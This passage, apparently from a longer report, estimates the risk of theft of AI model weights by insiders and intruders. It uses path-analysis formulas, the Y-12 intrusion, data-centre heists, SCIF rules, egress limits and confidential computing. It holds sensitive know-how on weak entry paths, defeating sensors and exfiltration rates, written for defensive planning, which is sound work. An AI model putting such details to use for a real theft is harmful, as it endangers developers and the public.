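A planner can use the same numbers to choose improvements. With the slower guards, an obstacle that delays intruders for another 60 seconds inside the door brings the probability back to 0.90, just as faster guards would. The same obstacle outside the fence does not raise the probability, because nobody knows yet that the intruders are there.

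Reaching the intruders isn't enough if they can fight their way past. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that guards who arrive in time gain control, whether the intruders surrender, flee or are captured or killed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives system effectiveness:

effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

With neutralisation at 0.9, effectiveness is 0.81 for the faster guards and 0.45 for the slower ones. Intruders on this path would get past the faster guards 19 per cent of the time and the slower ones 55 per cent of the time. Those chances would score 1 and 3 on RAND's feasibility scale, so a one-minute difference in response time changes the score by two points.

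The 0.9 is the weakest number in this example. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* multiplies the two probabilities for teaching purposes, taking neutralisation from a crude model, but calls that shortcut "now-discredited". US nuclear sites instead plan an attack in detail and simulate the whole fight, partly because the two probabilities depend on each other. Two guards might arrive in time to interrupt five intruders but be too few to overpower them, and waiting for colleagues would use up the remaining delay. Guards at commercial data centres are often unarmed and told to observe and call the police, in which case the planner should use the police's response time.

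A site's probability of interrupting intruders is the probability on its weakest path. Suppose the data centre also has a loading dock on the street, with no fence in front of it. The dock door detects intruders with probability 0.7, and they then need another 320 seconds to finish. Guards who respond within 300 seconds will arrive in time if the door detects the intruders, so the probability of interruption is 0.70 for this path and therefore for the whole site. A better fence sensor wouldn't change that. Using the weakest path assumes that attackers will find the dock and recognise it as the easiest way in, which is sensible for design but somewhat overstates the risk from intruders who haven't studied the building.

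### Allowing for uncertain times

Guards don't always need exactly 300 seconds, and some burglars open doors faster than others. *Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption* (EASI; Bennett, 1977) introduced a calculation that allows for this variation and was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator.

For each sensor, as *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook, explains, the planner multiplies the chance of detection by the chance that the message reaches the guards. The product is the probability of an alarm. EASI then estimates how likely the guards are to win the race that follows. Each task and the response itself have a mean time and a standard deviation. If the times vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, then

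P(guards arrive in time) = Φ[(mean time left − mean response time) ÷ √(variance of time left + variance of response time)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 0.5 when the two means are equal. The calculator then works along the path. It takes the chance that the first sensor raises an alarm and the guards arrive in time, adds the chance that the first sensor fails but the second raises an alarm in time, and so on.

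*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example in which a saboteur must pass a camera with a 0.3 chance of detection and two locked doors with sensors rated at 0.97. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and messages reach them 90 per cent of the time. The probability of interruption is 0.35, because the door sensors usually trigger too late for the guards to arrive in time. Raising the camera's detection chance to 0.8 increases that probability to 0.75, and halving the response time increases it to 0.91.

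For the invented data centre, we can assume that each time has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its mean, as in one of the Sandia course's exercises, and that messages always get through.

| Treatment of times | Guards average 300 seconds | Guards average 360 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Uncertain, using EASI | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The sharp drop between 300 and 360 seconds came mostly from treating the times as fixed. When the times are uncertain, the faster guards sometimes arrive too late after a door alarm, and the slower ones sometimes arrive in time.

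In the course's simplified version, which uses fixed times, planners enter a response time that guards can meet reliably rather than their average. Guards who average 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 90 would respond within about 415 seconds 90% of the time. That is longer than the 400 seconds left after the fence, so the simplified version gives a probability of zero. The calculation can therefore give 0.90, 0.66 or zero for the same guards and fences. Zero is a useful warning for someone deciding whether to improve the building, but 0.66 is the best of the three for estimating the threat because it doesn't include a hidden safety margin.

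Detection probabilities are uncertain as well. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) describes an extension by Terao and Suzuki that replaces EASI's single inputs with probability distributions. They ran 5,000 trials of an attack on a hypothetical nuclear facility with ten barriers and obtained a range of interruption probabilities. A range better reflects the uncertainty when nobody has measured the sensors' performance, but its accuracy still depends on the distributions the planner chooses.

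### When the target is a file

Thieves who steal uranium have to carry it out, so guards can still catch them at the gate. A copy of a file may leave the building before the intruder does, so a planner should set the deadline at the end of the copying. Copying 2 terabytes at an illustrative 1 gigabyte per second takes 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes. If intruders had to do this after entering the cage, even the cage alarm would give guards enough time, and the probability of interruption would be 0.99 for either guard team. If they can instead pull out the drives in 120 seconds, the original numbers apply. The planner needs to calculate both cases, and should give the faster one less weight if the developer has encrypted the drives well.

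Copying model weights also leaves the originals in place, so the theft may go unnoticed even after it is complete. In the Sandia course's main example, by contrast, a saboteur destroys a pump, and the course gives that last step a detection probability of 1 because the loss of a pump is hard to miss. ITPro's *Under the prevailing threat of ransomware, physical security is being forgotten* describes the theft of a backup database containing the bank details of some 5,000 members from a locked room at a London club. The club presumably discovered the theft because the backup was missing. If the thief had copied the database and left the backup in place, the club might never have found out.

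Attackers who want a secret copy therefore have good reason to avoid force. Suppose an intruder poses as a maintenance contractor, and the chance of detection is 0.1 at the fence, 0.2 at the door and 0.3 at the cage. The probability that anyone notices is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Extra delay or faster guards would not raise this probability, but identity checks that raised the chance of detection at the door to 0.8 would bring it to about 0.87.

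An intruder who only plants a device leaves before stealing anything. The defenders then have until the device delivers its data, which may be days, to find it, so inspecting the room matters more than how quickly guards respond.

### When an insider helps

The interruption formula multiplies the chances of missing the intruders at each obstacle, which is valid only if the misses are independent. An insider can violate that assumption by causing several misses at once. With fixed times and guards who take 300 seconds to respond, disabling the door sensor cuts the probability of interruption from 0.90 to 0.50, and disabling the fence sensor as well cuts it to zero. An insider could also help without touching a sensor, by leaving the cage unlocked. If that saves the intruders 120 seconds, only 280 seconds remain after a fence alarm, and the guards always arrive too late.

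If an insider disabled both sensors in one intrusion out of 20, the average probability of interruption would be 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. But one in 20 is probably too low for serious attackers. A gang that has recruited someone in the control room is more likely to go ahead than one that hasn't, so inside help will be more common among actual attempts than a survey of staff honesty would suggest. If half of all attempts had such help, the average would be 0.45.

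*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* uses two separate analyses for insiders. For outsiders with inside help, planners change the detection probabilities, delays and response times to reflect what the insider could do, then repeat the calculation. For an insider acting alone, they list possible strategies on worksheets and judge which protective measures would still work. Timing is less useful in this second case because an employee can stop when someone walks past and continue next week.

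The worksheets also suggest which jobs should be under two-person control. If one operator can silence the alarms for the whole building, that job may need a second person as much as entering the room with the weights does.

### Testing the numbers

The accuracy of the calculation depends on its inputs. Teaching material gives plausible values, such as 0.75 for a vibration sensor on a fence or 0.5 for a guard checking faces against badges, but these come from exercises, not trials. The Sandia course requires measurements from the site itself.

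In a sensor trial, testers climb, crawl or walk through the protected zone many times and count the alarms. The rule of three also limits what a trial with no misses can show. The sensor has to detect 29 out of 29 attempts to support a detection probability of at least 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 out of 299 to support 0.99. The trial tests only the sensor, which is one step in detection. If the sensor detects 95 per cent of intruders, the signal arrives 99 per cent of the time, and the operator recognises 60 per cent of real alarms as real, the overall detection probability is 0.56.

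Response times are easier to measure with unannounced drills. If guards at the invented data centre arrived in time in 18 of 20 drills, the planner could be fairly confident that their success rate was between 68 and 99 per cent. This range is wide, but it is a better estimate than a figure taken from a contract.

Force-on-force exercises test the whole system by having a mock attack team try to reach the target while the site's guards defend it, usually with laser equipment in place of live ammunition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs them at every commercial nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Under an earlier NRC programme in the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, although the operators knew the dates months in advance. Plants have strengthened their defences since then, so this result doesn't tell us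 how they would perform today, but it does show that a site can perform much worse than its plan predicts, even when the guards know an attack is coming.

Covert entry tests resemble a quiet theft more closely because the guards don't know about them. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had carried bomb components past guards at all ten of the high-security federal buildings they tested. With ten failures in ten tests, a true detection rate above about 26 per cent is unlikely. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Both kinds of site admit far more strangers than a data centre does, so these rates would be too pessimistic for the invented developer. They are still a good reason not to assume that a guard will notice a well-prepared visitor.

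Covert tests carry risks. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two testers at a county courthouse, even though the state's court administration had hired their company to test its security. A developer with armed guards would need to plan such tests carefully.

Guards may also learn about a test in advance. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, an inspector found a copy of a test in a guard company official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. The same office had reported in 2004 that some Y-12 guards saw computer simulations of a mock attack before the exercise. Before using a test's results, a planner should ask who knew about the test in advance.

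### The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

Y-12 stores much of the US supply of highly enriched uranium, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on it and hammered on the wall. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how nearly every part of the response failed.

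The sensors worked, and guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another camera showed the activists, but the officer operating it didn't notice them. A second officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. When guards heard the hammering, they took it for maintenance work, which often happened at night without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle, answering a phone call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

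In May 2012, two months before the intrusion, an official assessment found that Y-12's systems provided a high probability of detection. The Inspector General didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. In the Sandia method's terms, the sensing probability may well have been high while the chance that someone would correctly judge the alarm was low. The two officers' mistakes were probably not independent. A senior official thought that frequent false alarms and too much reliance on temporary fixes may have made the whole guard force complacent. Multiplying separate failure rates would not have accounted for this shared cause.

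The activists didn't try to enter the building, so the case doesn't prove that thieves could have got past the inner defences and taken uranium. One intrusion is also too little evidence to estimate how often Y-12's guards would have failed. The case is strongest as evidence about the inputs, because it shows that a well-funded site with good test results could have a much lower chance of interrupting intruders than its managers believed.

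A later Inspector General report found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without properly integrating its security systems, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a US watchdog group.

### Break-ins at data centres

Commercial data centres have had many thefts, but in most known cases the thieves wanted equipment. In the 2007 Chicago robbery that RAND cites, the intruders cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw and took at least 20 servers, according to the monitoring company Pingdom. In 2011 thieves broke into a Vodafone site in Basingstoke, apparently by knocking down a door, and hundreds of thousands of customers lost service. ITPro Today's *Data Center Theft KOs Vodafone Network update from March 2011* (2011) called such thefts unusual but gave no rate.

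Other thieves used deception. Nobody challenged the thieves at Easynet's main London data centre in 2006 because they apparently had valid swipe cards, according to Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007). In December 2007, robbers dressed as police officers got into a Verizon data centre near King's Cross. The Register's *Data centre looted in multimillion pound overnight heist* (2007) reported that they were not thought to have taken any data.

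Terry Ellis, who took part in the robbery, contradicted this much later in a self-published memoir. He claims he was assigned to steal around 80 servers holding incriminating bank files, according to magazine extracts in SoylentNews' *How a Gang of Thieves Pulled Off a Multimillion-Dollar Data Center Heist*. He says he had to get ten people inside, including four computer technicians. Nobody appears to have verified the story, and a convicted robber has reasons to embellish his crime. If it is true, the raid is probably the closest publicly known parallel to a physical theft of model weights.

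Thieves have taken storage devices containing personal data from offices. HostDime's *A Brief History of Server Room Heists* lists the 2013 theft of hard drives holding customer records from the video company Vudu and the 2015 theft of five servers holding information on 90,000 supporters from the charity Plan UK. Neither case shows that the thieves wanted the data.

The largest recent losses have happened on the road. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026) cites an NBC investigation that found over $100 million of computing equipment had been stolen in transit since June 2026. In some cases the driver was probably involved. AI demand is raising the value of such shipments, according to an industry comment quoted by Fortune (2026). New servers don't contain model weights, so these thefts shouldn't count as attempts to steal weights. But they suggest that organised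 groups now have the skills to steal AI hardware and buyers for it, and that matters for a developer that ships used drives between sites.

A planner can't turn these cases into a rate without knowing how many data centres were at risk and how many break-ins were never made public. News reports usually give the value of the stolen equipment but omit EASI's inputs, such as when the first alarm went off and how long the guards took to respond. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends several layers of protection and formal risk assessments, but gives no detection rates, delays or response times. Companies that hire testers to break into their data centres have little reason to publish the results. For now, the invented developer would have to measure its own building, and it couldn't easily tell how its results compared with the average.

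### The likelihood of an attack

Critics object that path analysis assumes that an attack takes place. An effectiveness of 0.81 means that the site would stop 81 per cent of the intrusions in the planner's scenario, however often they are attempted. If the yearly chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a successful intrusion is about 0.02 per cent a year. If it is 1 in 10, the chance is 1.9 per cent. Path analysis can't determine which estimate is closer, so a developer could spend millions on a fence to stop an intrusion that nobody would have attempted.

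Nuclear planners say they leave out the likelihood of an attack on purpose. Attacks on their sites are too rare to give a reliable rate, and a determined attacker may change plans once the defences change, so last year's rate may not apply. Planners can also use the calculation to rank improvements without knowing the rate. Raising effectiveness from 0.45 to 0.81 reduces successful intrusions by almost two-thirds, however many people try.

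This is a good argument for using the method to choose between a faster guard team and a stronger cage. It is a weaker argument for using it to choose between guards and better vetting, because their relative value depends on how often intruders and insiders make attempts. Nuclear sites can partly avoid that choice because regulators require them to defend against both. An AI developer with a limited budget usually can't, so it also needs at least a rough estimate of how often each kind of attempt will occur.

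## Secure buildings and limits on copying

Vetting reduces the chance that one of the fifty insiders tries to take the weights, and guards reduce the chance that intruders get away with them. A secure building and limits on copying work against both groups, because an engineer and a burglar in the same room face the same locked rack and slow connection. These measures do more to lower the chance that an attempt succeeds than the chance that somebody makes one.

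### What a SCIF consists of

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which can be single rooms or whole buildings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set the rules for SCIFs in 2010 in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). Thiergart and colleagues based the building rules in their draft SL5 standard on part of that directive. The table shows which part of a planner's estimate each feature changes.

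| Feature | What it involves | What it changes in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous enclosure | Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, and no windows unless safety rules require them | Number of ways in, and the delay on each |
| Entry vestibule | Two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person | Chance of detecting a stranger at the door |
| Alarms | Sensors on every way in, motion detectors inside, and guards within 5 or 15 minutes | Chance of detection, and response time |
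| Device ban | No phones or other wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Chance that a person inside can record or transmit anything |
| TEMPEST protection | Radio shielding and a conditioned power supply | Chance of theft by someone who never enters |

Under the alarm rule, guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock all the material in approved containers before leaving, and within five minutes if the material is in the open. Servers can't run inside a safe, so a data centre probably has to meet the five-minute limit. The faster guards in the earlier example responded in five minutes and interrupted intruders with probability 0.90. Guards who took 15 minutes would arrive too late on that path even if the fence alarm had gone off.

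TEMPEST protection stops eavesdroppers from reconstructing data from the signals that equipment gives off. Such eavesdropping would be far too slow to steal the weights themselves, but it could steal an encryption key. At an illustrative one bit per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from a US think tank, lists encryption keys as a typical target of such attacks and judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. TEMPEST protection therefore matters most when a thief could also get an encrypted copy of the weights.

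SCIFs also have soundproofing, which protects research ideas much more than weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore base the choice of ICD 705 rules on whether a developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and stolen know-how.

The government accredits its own SCIFs. Under the draft standard, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager would approve the building instead, and the draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. The intrusion at Y-12 is a good reason for caution, since even an official assessment there gave managers too much confidence. A planner should base estimates for a self-certified building on tests of its doors, alarms and guards, because the certificate alone is weak evidence of how they perform.

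### How the building rules compare

Ordinary data centres already have some of these protections. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends badges, biometric readers, guards, and cameras whose footage the operator keeps for 90 days. Footage mainly helps investigators after a theft, and only if they start before it is deleted. Google first questioned Linwei Ding about 18 months after his first upload, when a 90-day archive would have held nothing from the first 15 months.

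The next table compares those baseline controls, which stand in for commercial practice, with the levels in RAND (2024) and the draft SL5 standard.

| Rules | Entry | Devices and emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial baseline | Badges, biometric readers, guards, cameras | Tracking and destruction of old hardware |
| RAND SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas; hourly sweeps for intruders | Monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices |
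| RAND SL4 | More guards and sensors; a detailed log of all access | No devices near the machines; protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks |
| RAND SL5 | Much heavier guarding; supervision of everyone who enters | Rigorous device inspections; most communication disabled in hardware |
| Draft SL5 standard | Vestibules at every entrance and exit; escorts for anyone without the highest level of vetting | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones; shielded rooms and racks |

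The SL3 sweeps are more likely to catch a thief who takes longer. Suppose an intruder starts at a random moment and a sweep always finds anyone who is there. An hourly sweep has a 56 per cent chance of catching someone who needs 33 minutes to copy the file, but only a 3 per cent chance of catching someone who pulls out the drives in two minutes. An insider who knows the schedule can start just after a sweep, so the sweep times should vary.

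Monthly sweeps for devices leave a much longer gap. A device planted at a random time stays in place for 15 days on average before the next sweep. At 1 megabit per second, it could send out about 160 gigabytes in that time, or 8 per cent of the invented developer's file. At 1 gigabit per second, it could send the whole file on the first day. RAND's monthly sweep is therefore adequate only if something else keeps the outgoing connection slow.

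The draft SL5 standard divides a site into red zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to it. Red zones must cover the server hall and every place from which someone can reach protected information over the network. If the hypothetical developer's researchers work in a San Francisco office with such a connection, that office also needs a continuous enclosure, vestibules and shielding. The rule closes a gap, since an intruder might find an office easier to enter than a guarded data centre, but it is probably one of the most expensive in the draft.

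Shielded racks add a second barrier inside the room. The draft requires them to weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, letting through only one ten-billionth of the power. A shielded rack might protect against a visiting technician with a hidden receiver, which room shielding can't do. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether systems that handle the weights need a separate rack, room or building.

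### What the common standards leave out

A developer can't close these gaps just by complying with a familiar security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) assessed how well widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST, fit a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that they work well in the settings they were written for, which did not include AI training. Data-centre standards in particular rarely recommend adequate protection against emissions except for classified work.

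According to the same review, existing standards don't sufficiently cover who may access checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a planner who counts only one copy of the invented developer's file may be overlooking dozens of near-complete copies on a nearby storage system.

NIST has started to write guidance specifically for AI data centres, but its first document doesn't cover the building. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, physical infrastructure, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. NIST released it on 27 July 2026 as the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239, with comments due by 25 September.

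The draft is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts, so this one could eventually become binding on some developers. The firm's summary shows that the draft discusses insider threats and confidential computing, but planners will need another source for numbers on doors, alarms or guards.

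### Fewer copies and restricted interfaces

A building protects only the copies inside it. RAND's SL2 requires the developer to keep weights on servers and off laptops, and either to prevent stray copies or to search for them regularly. SL3 allows only a few centrally managed copies, on dedicated machines. As an illustration, if each location independently had a 2 per cent chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft per year across five locations would be almost 10 per cent.

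RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. No employee has a reason to open the copy, so any access sets off an alarm. Many experts consider decoys ineffective, and an insider who knows where the real weights are has no need to look for another copy.

A restricted interface lets staff use the weights without being able to read them. At SL3, RAND recommends ending direct read access, even for authorised users, except on an isolated network. It describes three arrangements for restricting access.

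- **Approved functions.** Staff can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For example, a user can send text to the model and get text back. Certification is harder than it sounds, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless but will eventually return all of them if someone runs it often enough.
- **Limited output.** Researchers can run any code they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can come out.
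- **An isolated room.** Staff have free access to the weights on machines with no outside connections, in a room where security staff stop storage devices from entering or leaving.

RAND would allow 100 people to use the second arrangement and 50 to use the third. It warns that many existing workflows fit none of the three, including those that rely on popular software for debugging or for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. These tools need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rebuild them or work in the isolated room.

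RAND's experts disagree over whether access has to fall to the low tens of people. Restricted interfaces could ease that dispute, because the risk depends on what people can do with their access as well as on how many have it. Suppose each person has the same 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting theft as before. If fifty people have direct access and half of all attempts succeed, the yearly chance of a theft is about 0.25 per cent. If a thousand people work through a restricted interface that only 1 per cent of attempts defeat, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. The success rates are illustrative, but they show that a large group with restricted access can be safer than a small one with direct access. This holds only if the interface works as well as its designers believe, and all thousand people could exploit a single flaw in it.

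The interface also needs administrators to maintain it. If five of them can bypass it, the planner should treat them as a separate group with direct access. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting theft in a given year, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 0.05 per cent a year, a tenth of the figure for all fifty.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the file's size, which IAPS regards as the reason weights are unusually defensible. The time a thief needs is

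time = file size ÷ permitted rate

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so transferring it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Limit on total outflow | Full file (2 terabytes) | Reduced version (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 20 gigabytes per year | 100 years | 10 years |
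| 400 kilobytes per hour | 571 years | 57 years |

The right-hand column is there because a thief may not need the whole file. Developers can store each weight with less precision, often as little as four bits, and the model still performs reasonably well. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less.

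A planner can also set the limit based on how long the model will be worth stealing. If that is two years and the useful size is 200 gigabytes, a limit of about 25 kilobits per second would make the theft take the full two years. A stricter limit would leave some margin for further advances in compression.

RAND's example limits differ more than they appear to. It suggests letting out less than 1 per cent of the weights per year in total, which is 20 gigabytes for the invented developer. A limit of 400 kilobytes per hour would allow 3.5 gigabytes per year, well below that total. (RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is almost 900.) RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could release 600 gigabytes per year, or 30 per cent of the weights.

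One dishonest researcher with such a quota would need 167 years to remove the full file. A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 3.3 years, or four months for the reduced version. The hypothetical developer should therefore limit the total that all accounts can remove, as well as each person's quota.

Slowing a theft also gives the developer more time to notice it, so the same monitoring works better on a slower connection. Suppose monitoring has a 2 per cent chance per day of detecting a steady leak. If copying the full file takes 185 days, the chance of detecting the leak before the copy is complete is about 98 per cent. The chance falls to 31 per cent for the reduced version, which takes 18.5 days, and to below 1 per cent at 1 gigabit per second, even for the full file.

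The limit has to cover every connection. IAPS notes that attackers could send weights out through the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, or through covert channels. Anyone who gains control of the software could bypass a software limit, so RAND's SL4 and the draft SL5 standard both enforce the limit in hardware. The draft places the systems that use the weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that already has no outside connections, and applies the hardware limit to everything that leaves an enclave.

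RAND describes the debate over output limits as heated. Some experts called the limits an incredibly useful way to prevent theft that needn't interfere with legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The experts may disagree partly because they had different systems in mind.

If a token takes up about four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens per second, a 1-megabit-per-second connection can serve about 625 users at once. That might be enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. A connection fast enough for the chatbot could carry out all the model's weights in hours. For a public service, the developer therefore has to rely more on checking outgoing data, for example by allowing only text and flagging unusual volumes.

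The draft SL5 standard is written mainly for a developer that uses its models internally to automate research, which suits a strict bandwidth limit much better than external use does. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only summaries, or by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They acknowledge that limiting bandwidth works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. A very capable model of a few gigabytes would need a different defence.

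### When the file leaves in a pocket

An egress limit does not stop a thief who carries the data out. A file that would take 185 days to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection fits on one portable drive, so the limit protects the file only to the extent that the device ban and exit checks work.

Suppose the entrance and exit searches each find a hidden drive 70 per cent of the time. Someone who brings in an empty drive and leaves with a full one gets past both searches 9 per cent of the time if the searches are independent, and more often if the same tired guard does both. Someone who takes a drive that is already in a server has to get past only the exit search, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but both thefts have to get past the exit search, so the better search probably belongs there. Many workplaces concentrate instead on who and what comes in.

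A developer that installs an egress limit without exit checks may gain very little protection against its own staff, because an engineer who would have sent the file over the network can carry it out on a drive instead. The limit is more valuable against a remote hacker, who can't carry a drive out of the building.

Strict limits can also make physical transport more common. Under the draft SL5 standard, any transfer that exceeds an enclave's limit must be made on encrypted physical media. If the invented developer opened a second data centre, it would have to send the weights there by courier, so drives holding the complete model would regularly leave the building with permission. Each trip needs its own estimate, and the keys should travel separately so that a stolen drive is useless alone.

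### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting them only inside a protected part of the processor. In a step called attestation, the processor proves to a remote system that it is genuine and running approved software before it receives the key. Even an administrator with full control of the rest of the machine shouldn't be able to read the weights.

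For the invented developer, this could remove most system administrators from the group that can read the file. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 overwhelmingly supported the technology as the next strategic step, but RAND did not yet consider it ready for production. *AI Security Priorities* ranked the technology fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness.

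Confidential computing provides much less assurance against someone who can handle the machine than against someone working remotely. Thiergart and colleagues point out that vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks, so a product can meet its specification and still fail against an intruder with the right equipment. In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used confidential-computing processors. Confidential computing should therefore lower a planner's estimate of the threat from a dishonest remote administrator more than the estimate for a technician alone with the server.

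In RAND's feasibility scores, experts gave states a 20 to 60 per cent chance of penetrating hardware protection. They did so before the 2025 research became public, so the true chances may be higher, at least for hardware of that generation. The locked room around the server is therefore more important, even though vendors often present encryption as a reason to worry less about who is in it.

The draft SL5 standard calls for considerably more protection than current chips offer. It specifies that the AI chip itself, instead of the host computer's main processor, should control who can read the chip's memory, that there should be tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exists, and that links between chips should be encrypted. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for memory isolation and code checks. Current products also can't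 stop an attacker from combining several individually approved operations to get data out. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC addresses part of this problem by having the chip check the order of operations, but according to the draft, its use for real workloads is an open question.

### What developers have deployed

When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. It expected to lower these limits until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit is closer to the first or last row of the egress table.

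Statements like this are evidence that a measure exists, but they don't show how well it works. Before changing an estimate by much, a planner would want to know the rate limit, which connections it covers, who can raise it, and whether an independent team has tried to get a dummy file out. A developer may have good reasons not to publish those details, but it could share them with an auditor.

Lisa Thiergart, the draft standard's lead author, estimated in her May 2025 talk *Security* that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. She thought that some of the most advanced might have begun on SL4 and that other developers were well behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no developer had published such a rating. The estimate is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about any particular company today.

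### Cost and delay

Reliable prices for SL4 or SL5 are hard to find, but RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A developer with 1,000 employees would need a team of 50. At an illustrative $400,000 per person per year, that team would cost $20 million annually, excluding any spending on physical security such as doors.

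Lead times may be a bigger obstacle than money. IAPS found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later. Chip designers have to include hardware protections before they finalise a design, a process that takes years. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A planner who expects a state to become interested in the weights in 2028 therefore has to make some decisions about buildings and chips well before there is any evidence of an attack.

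Researchers would also work more slowly. The draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. Each enclave must be in a single facility, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The draft mentions a speculative alternative in which training updates are carried between sites on drives once a day. In her talk, Thiergart said she thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to remote data centres, and that dividing up information the way governments do would make research prohibitively slow.

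A developer could start with the systems that need the least flexibility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It claims developers could build them today with proven technology, whereas RAND's 2024 report considered SL5 unachievable at the time. The newer design avoids much of the difficulty by accepting fixed software, limited connections and very restricted entry. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it wouldn't protect the copies researchers use every day.

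## Combining the estimates into one rating

The hypothetical developer now has estimates for theft by its own staff and for theft by intruders. Before deciding what to spend on preventing each, its managers need comparable figures and a rough total. The calculation is short, but it can mislead them if it leaves out how the routes to theft are connected or how an attacker would react to the defences.

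### The formula and the attack tree

For a single route, the chance of theft is still P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt), and multiplying that by the consequence gives the expected loss. To combine several routes, planners draw an attack tree, a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are the ways to reach it. Where an attacker must complete every step on a branch, the planner multiplies the chances of the steps, each assuming that the earlier ones worked. Where any one branch is enough and the branches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

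1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The developer's tree has two branches, with illustrative figures for one year:

- **An insider takes the weights.** One of the fifty tries (0.5 per cent) and succeeds (30 per cent), which gives 0.15 per cent.
- **Intruders take the weights.** A team tries to break in (1 per cent) and gets past the guards (19 per cent), which gives 0.19 per cent.

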